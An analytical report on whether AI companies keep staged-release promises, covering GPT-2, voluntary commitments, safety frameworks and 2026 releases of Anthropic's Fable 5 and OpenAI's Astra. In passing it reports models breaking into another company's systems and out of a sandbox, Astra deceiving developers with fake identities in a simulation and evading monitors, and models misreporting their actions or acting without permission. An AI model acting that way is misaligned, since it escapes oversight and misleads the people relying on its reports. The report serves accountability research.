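# Checking whether AI companies release models as cautiously as they say

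## What staged release means and what companies have promised

Staged release means opening an AI model to successively larger groups of users, with time or conditions between the steps. The company watches what each group does with the model and fixes what it can before admitting more people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the practice well known in 2019 with a language model called GPT-2. Since 2023, OpenAI and its competitors have also made public promises about tests and safeguards before a release. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company that makes one usually also judges whether it has kept it. Outsiders (customers, journalists, researchers, governments) have to rely on what the company publishes and what its staff and testers reveal. How much they can check depends a good deal on how the company worded the promise.

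### Terms

Under *restricted access*, only people or organisations the company has approved can use a model. *General availability* begins when ordinary customers can use it without individual approval. A *release condition* is something the company says it must do or show before it widens access, such as finishing a round of outside testing or bringing a safeguard up to a certain standard.

A model can be broadly available for some uses and restricted for others. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would at first get access for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra's release date therefore depends on the function and the user.

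A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is the safety and capability report that a company publishes for a model. A *safety framework* is the company's standing set of published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Most frameworks use *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act. An outsider judging a release often starts by comparing the card with the framework.

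### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a text by predicting the next word, on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released only the smallest of four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI also expected other groups to reproduce the work, but it thought that withholding the weights (the trained parameters, with which anyone can run a model) would limit how many did so at first and leave time to discuss what researchers should publish.

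*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) dates the later steps by month. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) gives the exact day of the last step.

| Date | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Published a technical paper; withheld the training data and the larger models |
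| May 2019 | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four versions; shared the two larger ones with partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Published a report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Published the weights, a detector for GPT-2 text and a model card |

(OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

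OpenAI's February post contains no release schedule. Its only promise with a date was to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, which OpenAI did in August. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, explaining that the gaps between releases would give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate each stage before the next.

Each of these stages was the release of a different size of model, which anyone could then download. Staged release now more often means gradually giving more users access to a single model. GPT-2's release included a version of this too, since partners had restricted access to the unreleased models. By August there were four partners, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the agreement, partners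 could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

In August OpenAI said that it planned to release the full model "in a few months", but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change this plan. Its partners' research was making it more cautious at that point. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. By November the evidence was mixed. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had written in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI nevertheless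 released the full model, reporting that readers found it only slightly more credible than the version already out (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale) and that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

There is no way to say whether OpenAI met its own conditions for releasing GPT-2, because it had not set any. It had listed factors that might change its mind, but not what results would do so. The GPT-2 record is good evidence of when each step came and what reasons the company gave, but it is not enough to settle whether the last step was premature.

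### Where the promises come from

Companies made the first large set of promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, two of which bear directly on release. The first is to red-team models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour) for all major public releases, with help from independent experts. The second is to publish a report for each significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The other six deal with matters such as protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and marking AI-generated images and sound.

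The introduction to the text mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but the commitments themselves contain no deadline for the report, no waiting period and no test result that would stop a release. The July signatories' promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company could release a model slightly behind the leaders without having to report on it. The September version used the company's own best model as the comparison instead.

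In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the commitments included no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They had to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score 16 signatories, whose average was 53%. They also point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

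The second set is stricter about release, and came closer than any earlier joint promise by the industry to a commitment to hold a model back. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to a common text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. "In the extreme", a signatory would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

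The agreement has weaknesses. Each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. According to a note at the end of the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the note doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

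Company safety frameworks are the third source, and the most detailed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set out when the company would halt a deployment, and eight set out when it would halt development. The frameworks from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA had no condition for halting deployment, so an outsider learns little from a framework's existence without reading it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

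The statements companies make at a launch can be the most concrete about who gets access, but they are often vague about when. For Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses, OpenAI promised access for a small group of "alpha testers", with wider access "afterward" through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. It gave no date or condition for the wider access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

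### High and Critical in OpenAI's framework

Much of the argument about releases in 2026 concerns two words in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The worry is that these abilities could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars.

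A model reaches **High** when it significantly increases a danger that already exists. In biology, that means giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and must protect the model against theft during development. A model reaches **Critical** when it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

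For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two descriptions:

- With the right tools, and with no person helping, it can find flaws that a program's makers do not know about and write working attacks that use them. It can do this for flaws of every level of seriousness, across many well-protected systems that matter in the real world. (Security specialists call such unknown flaws "zero-days", because the makers have had no time to fix them.)
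- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

The High level is lower on both counts. It covers a model that can automate whole operations against *reasonably* well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws useful to an attacker. OpenAI placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Part of the evidence was an expert-led test in which the model broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, but a threshold of this kind gives outside specialists a basis for disputing whether a model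 has reached it.

The release condition gives outsiders much less to check. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" sets no standard by which an outsider could say that a given safeguard falls short. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this complaint when the second version appeared, saying that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the release condition but too harsh about the rest, because the duty to halt development until a Critical standard exists is about as definite as anything in these documents.

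### How a promise and a release come apart

A company can open access sooner than it announced. Suppose it says that only approved testers will have a model for 60 days, but ordinary customers find it in their accounts on day 20. A dated announcement and a dated page showing customer access are enough to establish the gap, but not that the company chose it, because models can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked 12 days later.

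A company can also open access before it has met a condition, and the release date may not show whether the condition was met. If the company promised to wait for its outside testers to finish, it keeps the promise only if they have finished by the time of release, whether that takes six days or six months. The company or the testers usually hold the evidence, so this kind of breach is harder to prove than a release before a promised date.

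A company can also change its promise before a release. The release then complies with the current rules, and only someone who kept the old text will notice that it would have broken the earlier ones. Rewriting a rule is not bad faith in itself, and a company that finds its rules obsolete ought to revise them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after finding the original, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The Seoul signatories promised to announce changes of approach publicly and give their reasons, so they would break that promise by rewriting a rule silently, but not by announcing and explaining a weaker one.

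A quick release does not by itself show that a company broke a promise. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out Critical for the model. That is quick for the first model the company had placed at its highest level of danger, and a reader may reasonably find it worrying. But OpenAI's framework makes release depend on safeguards and sets no number of days, and on 1 September the company had said only that Astra would be available "soon". Anyone alleging a broken promise would have to show that the safeguards were not good enough, and the short interval is at most a reason to look into them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that staged releases have no standard timetable, though serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI chose to take nine months to release GPT-2 and would not have broken a promise by taking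 two.

### What an outsider needs in order to check

Two invented promises show the difference that wording makes. A vague one might read, "We will widen access gradually, once we are confident that appropriate safeguards are in place." A precise one might read, "Until 1 March, only the organisations on our published list can use the model. We will open it to paying customers no sooner than 30 days after the outside laboratory named in the system card publishes its test report, and not while that report lists an unfixed critical flaw."

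| What the outsider needs | Vague promise | Precise promise |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger | The company's own confidence | A published report with no unrepaired critical flaw |
| An action | "Widen access", to nobody in particular | Opening the model to paying customers |
| A date | None | Not before 1 March, and at least 30 days after the report |
| Something observable | Nothing | The list, the report, and the first day an ordinary account works |

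With the vague promise, the company could open the model to everyone the next morning and say that it had been confident, whereas the precise one would let any customer with an account catch an early opening by checking the date. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it. Even with the precise promise, someone has to decide what makes a flaw critical and whether the laboratory tested the same model that customers received. Precision also doesn't guarantee caution, since a company could promise to wait three days, do so, and learn nothing in that time.

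Most promises have only some of the four parts. OpenAI's plan for Astra's cybersecurity functions includes an action, which is to release them to testers first and Daybreak Blue users later, but it has no trigger or date for the second step. The Critical rule in OpenAI's framework has a clear trigger and action, but outsiders cannot see the action. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks in 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems during a test, and outsiders know about the pause because OpenAI told them.

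## Dated records of staged releases in 2026

The easiest way for an outsider to check a staged release is to compare two dated lists. One records every announcement the company made about the model, including any condition it set for wider access, and the other records each time more people actually gained access. The comparison shows whether the steps came in the promised order and how long each one lasted.

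The method needs no inside information, but it does require care in choosing which dates to record. Companies edit their web pages, so the best source for a promise is a copy someone saved the day it was made. A company may say it has released a model days before ordinary users can access it. Access can also change because a government blocks a model or someone leaks it, so the list should include who caused each change.

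In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each warned publicly about a new model's hacking abilities, held the model back, and had a product on the market within weeks. Anthropic took 63 days from its first announcement to general availability, and OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning to the start of release.

### Anthropic: from Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding security flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software, and withheld it from ordinary customers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the central passage of the announcement the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary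 to me*, so there is a record of its wording separate from Anthropic's site.

Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". It eventually wanted customers to use models of that class safely and at scale, but it first needed "to make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It said it would launch and refine new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk.

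Outsiders could watch for the Opus step. The statement about general availability is only a plan, and it covers one named model, not its successors. Release depends on progress on safeguards, and Anthropic didn't say how it would measure that progress. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, doesn't supply a measure either. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. The restriction was voluntary, and Anthropic could end it on its own terms.

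| Date | Days since 7 April | What happened | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| 16 April | 9 | Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with new cyber safeguards | No change |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once each met security requirements |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordinary customers (Fable 5); vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
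| 12 June | 66 | The US government issued an export control directive | Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 84 | The Commerce Department lifted the controls | Access began to return the next day |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported the Opus release nine days after Anthropic promised it. Anthropic had said it would test the safeguards, which block requests that look like high-risk hacking, on less capable models, and its launch post presented Opus 4.7 as the first of these. Customers had Opus 4.7 for 54 days before Fable 5 was released.

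It is less clear how much that trial contributed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an automated attacker, built from an earlier Claude model, that tries to get a target model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker can split a task into pieces or start over when a safeguard blocks it. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. So the safeguards that customers had been using since April let through most of these attacks, and Fable 5 was released with much stricter ones. Anthropic may have kept the Opus safeguards loose on purpose, since those models were less dangerous. Either way, the Opus release did not fully test the system that Anthropic later relied on.

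On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the partner group, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking and repairing them, but did not say how many had been repaired. The first partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before a public model of the same class appeared on 9 June, while the new ones had a week at most. Partners kept some of their head start after that, because the public version came without the hacking abilities.

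#### What Anthropic added before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model, but Fable 5 has extra filters. To detect hacking misuse, a small detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model trained to recognise misuse, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Other filters cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its answers, and work on building competing frontier models.

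Much depends on these filters, because the model behind them is stronger than the one Anthropic withheld in April. Anthropic tested its models on writing working exploits for known flaws in Firefox. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 nevertheless gives a hacker no more help than Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers the hacker's requests, but this is true only as long as the filters work.

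According to the system card, people in a public contest attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, about 100,000 times by 5 June. Anthropic estimates that this took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks at once, and only two attacks succeeded on single tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* described the 1,000 hours as testing of Fable 5's safeguards, but contestants attacked Fable 5 itself in a separate private contest, which drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic also listed as limits that contestants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block, and that the private contest was short.

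The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further against the final safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It also warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long its staff took.

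According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with AISI's account, since AISI's jailbreak was partial, but Anthropic's statement alone gives a more favorable impression of the models' resistance to attack.

Anthropic's stated standard was that the filters should survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This sort of measure was missing in April. But Anthropic published the standard in the same document as the results, on the day of release, and whether Fable 5 met it depends on whether a partial jailbreak counts as a failure.

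#### The statement of 2 June

The most awkward item in Anthropic's record is its statement, a week before the launch, that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". This appeared in the post that expanded Project Glasswing. On 9 June, in a launch statement quoted by Help Net Security, the company said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

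Anthropic is unlikely to have gone from lacking these safeguards to relying on them in the seven days between the two statements, because contestants had already made their 100,000 attempts by 5 June and the filters must have existed in some form before that. A more charitable reading is that on 2 June Anthropic meant safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model for defensive security work while stopping attackers. It described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge, which Fable 5 avoids by blocking most security work, including legitimate work. This reading fits the product, but a water company that read the post on 2 June had no reason to expect a public Mythos-class model the following week.

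Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", leaving precision for later. It accepted more false alarms so that it could release sooner, and those false alarms mostly affected honest users. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 now largely because it felt more confident in its guardrails, which may well be true but which no outsider can check.

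#### The government's suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary, calls the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls. On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a notice that Willison also preserved, that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

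These weeks do not belong in any measure of Anthropic's caution, because the company did not choose the pause. Somebody who checked on 20 June would have found Fable 5 unavailable and might have wrongly credited Anthropic with holding it back. The suspension is also not good evidence that the safeguards had failed, because Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

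Access to the less restricted version has widened more slowly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic was working on a standard way for vetted users to apply for Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic kept to the literal wording of its April statement. It tried safeguards on an Opus model first, and the model it opened to the public was a successor to Mythos Preview with its most dangerous abilities blocked.

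### OpenAI: Astra

OpenAI's record is shorter and leaves more open. It begins with the warning of 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

| Date | Days since 7 August | What OpenAI did | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | Gave the first warning; paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI staff, and outside testers as OpenAI arranged it |
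| 28 August | 21 | Restarted a large training run for later versions of Astra | No change |
| 1 September | 25 | Confirmed the Critical level; declared its safeguards sufficient for release | No change |
| 3 September | 27 | Began the release | Selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme |
| "In the coming days" | Not stated | Planned to open Astra to paying customers and developers | Ordinary customers |

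#### What OpenAI paused

TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* says in its subheading that OpenAI had paused Astra a month earlier. OpenAI's own statements describe a two-week pause covering only certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems better, restricted their network connections and expanded monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under the new controls.

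In the pause of 7 August, by contrast, OpenAI stopped any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each piece of work could resume once it complied, so the pause had no single end date. Some large reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) stayed paused longer. OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

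The runs delayed longest were for *future* versions of Astra. Those delays may have slowed OpenAI's work on its next models, but they did not hold back the model it released on 3 September. OpenAI also said it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but it gave no original release date, so an outsider cannot work out how long that delay was. Nor did it publish the start and end dates of the two-week pause or how much training stopped. From its description, the pause could have covered most of the company's computing power or only a few experiments.

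#### What happened between the warning and the release

On 7 August OpenAI said that it was expanding tests of its safeguards, that monitors would watch every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools), and that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. On 1 September it reported that Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did.

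In the same post, OpenAI said that the safeguards were good enough for release and that it was performing a new wave of red-teaming. Two days later, the system card described new rounds of automated red-teaming as complete. OpenAI may already have had plenty of evidence, but it announced its conclusion while relevant tests were still running, which suggests that it did not expect them to change that conclusion.

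At least one of the promised outside tests was reported independently. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that AISI had built a simulation of the summer's incidents to see whether Astra would also break out of its assigned task. In the simulation, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its task and created fake identities to deceive the developers. OpenAI, by contrast, had found zero attempts in its own traps. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but OpenAI had not published beforehand how much a bad result from an outside tester should count against a release.

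#### When ordinary customers got access

On 3 September, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing Astra that day. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the first users were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow in the coming days. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised hours after the launch for a "messy rollout" and promised to widen access quickly.

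Neither report gives the date when ordinary accounts first got access to Astra. It was after 3 September and probably within the month, because on 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on the model. The 27 days therefore run from the first warning to the first restricted release, and general availability took somewhat longer. A customer's dated usage log or an archived copy of OpenAI's release notes from that week could establish the date, so such records are worth saving at the time.

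It is also uncertain whether the delay for ordinary customers had anything to do with safety. TechRadar reported that paying users were initially supposed to get Astra too, and Altman treated the wait as a fault the company was hurrying to fix. An apology would be odd if OpenAI had planned the Daybreak stage to watch for problems before admitting more people. OpenAI's restriction on Astra's advanced hacking functions, announced two days earlier, is much better evidence of deliberate staging.

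### Fast work or easy conditions?

Both companies can argue that calendar days are a poor measure of care. Both built on earlier work. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February, when it first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic based its filters on an approach it had already published. Testing can also be done faster, because automated attacks can run around the clock and a contest can collect 1,000 hours of human effort in much less time than one team could. A company that puts many people and a lot of computing power on a problem may finish in a month work that used to take a year.

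The companies also changed their safeguards in ways that had drawbacks for them. Anthropic sent its customers' hacking and advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and expected to annoy some of them. OpenAI held up training and added monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which it said took significant computing power. Both could add that waiting has risks. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, so defenders needed strong models soon. On this account, the conditions were real, and the companies met them quickly because they worked hard.

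A sceptic would reply that the companies did not set any of these impressive numbers as targets before they had the results. Anthropic did not say in April that its automated attacker would have to fail on 95% of tasks, and OpenAI did not say in August what share of jailbreaks Astra would have to refuse. Without a figure set in advance, a company can look at its test results after any length of time and decide that they are good enough. "Make progress" is an especially weak condition, since nearly any improvement satisfies it.

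Both launches also went ahead despite unfavourable evidence. AISI had partially jailbroken Fable 5. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra succeeded in some tests where it was told to evade its monitors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, told readers not to take much comfort from the drop in bad behaviour. In a comment quoted by Transformer, he wrote that a fall from a high rate to about zero on specific tests looked to him like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI covering up particular symptoms and leaving their cause alone. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the traps related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

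The dates would be much the same under either account, so they can't show which is right. The sceptic is right about the wording, because neither company published a condition that an outsider could have found unmet. But that doesn't mean the companies would have released the models regardless of the test results. Anthropic did somewhat better than OpenAI because it named an observable step in advance and then took it, and because it published outside testers' criticisms of its safeguards at launch. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting Astra's reduced monitorability, which it could have played down.

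The two accounts predict different things about a model that does badly in testing. If the conditions are loose enough to fit any result, the company can be expected to release that model too.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, 25 days after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that the company had aimed to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model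 After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's confirmation the same day.

The cancellation is the best evidence in the 2026 record that a safety test at OpenAI can stop a launch. Cancelling a product costs a company far more than publishing a cautious blog post. According to Zeff, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help, so OpenAI was giving up something it could have sold. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which was bad timing because companies like to have something new to show at such events. A named executive also gave reasons specific enough that later evidence might contradict them.

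Outsiders can verify little of this story. Anyone with an account could check whether GPT-6.1 Astra was available in October. But OpenAI's statements to reporters are the only source for the test findings and for the claims that the model was otherwise ready, that its release was planned for October, and that the findings were the reason for halting it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. He wanted an independent way to find out how the company makes such decisions. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

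It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI sacrificed commercially by cancelling the launch. An agent that acts without permission and then misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Customers would complain, and some might sue. OpenAI could have cancelled the launch only to protect its reputation, or because it had a better model coming, and given the same explanation. This doesn't make the decision less sensible, but it makes the case weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but its safety staff objected to.

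It is also unclear what "the bar" was. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, but OpenAI does not seem to require a new model to match the last one in every respect. It released GPT-6 Astra even though that model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, a decline OpenAI called serious. Either some kinds of decline count for more than others, the size of the decline matters, or OpenAI decides case by case. Each policy is defensible, but an outsider cannot tell from these two decisions which one the company follows.

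Comparing with other companies' models doesn't help much either. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic describes a case during internal use when Mythos 5 said it had tested a piece of work end to end but hadn't. That sounds like the first of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, yet Anthropic released Mythos 5. Without knowing how often each model does this on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's standard was stricter or its model was worse.

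Even politicians who ask AI companies directly may not get answers. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), on a news discussion site, reproduces a post in which Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation. He wrote that without mandatory safety and testing standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier called on OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, and said he was still waiting for answers to key questions about it.

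OpenAI could make the cancellation much easier to check without releasing the model. It could publish the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor on the tests that led to the cancellation, along with the required score and the date it set that score. An outside evaluator who had used the model could confirm the results. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a precedent for most of this. In April, Anthropic published a full system card for the model without making it generally available, which it had not done for any earlier model.

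## Document histories: late safety reports and rewritten promises

To check a release against a company's promises, an outsider needs to know the release date, what the company had published by then, and what its rules required at the time. Companies fail in two ways that leave traces in their documents. They publish a promised safety report late or never, or they rewrite a promise before it comes due.

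### How to compare versions

Comparing versions of a document is mostly clerical work. A researcher saves a copy when the document appears and another when it changes, then runs both through a program that marks every added and deleted word. Lawyers call the result a redline, and some companies publish their own. If nobody saved a copy, a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may hold one stamped with the time of capture. Archives rarely capture a page at the moment of an edit, but the edit must have happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first copy with the new wording. The researcher then checks whether the company's change log mentions the edit, and which model the company released next.

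A company can defeat these checks by replacing a file at the same web address without saying so, or by leaving an awkward deletion out of the change log. If it edits a page twice between archive captures, the archive has no copy of the version in between. A gap in the archive also doesn't prove that a document was missing.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". In the edition dated 9 May, Google replaced that sentence with one saying it might update model cards from time to time. Google may have decided to put the dangerous-capability results in another report, but the new edition's opening notice doesn't explain the deletion. The cover gives only the date of the update, so someone who opened the file in June could not have learned from that page when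 the card first appeared or that Google had promised more reports. The April text survives because another website kept a copy.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, has the same weakness. It gives only the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, so the list no longer shows the April date either. An update date can still show that a card was published on time if it matches the launch date, but a later date doesn't show whether the card was late.

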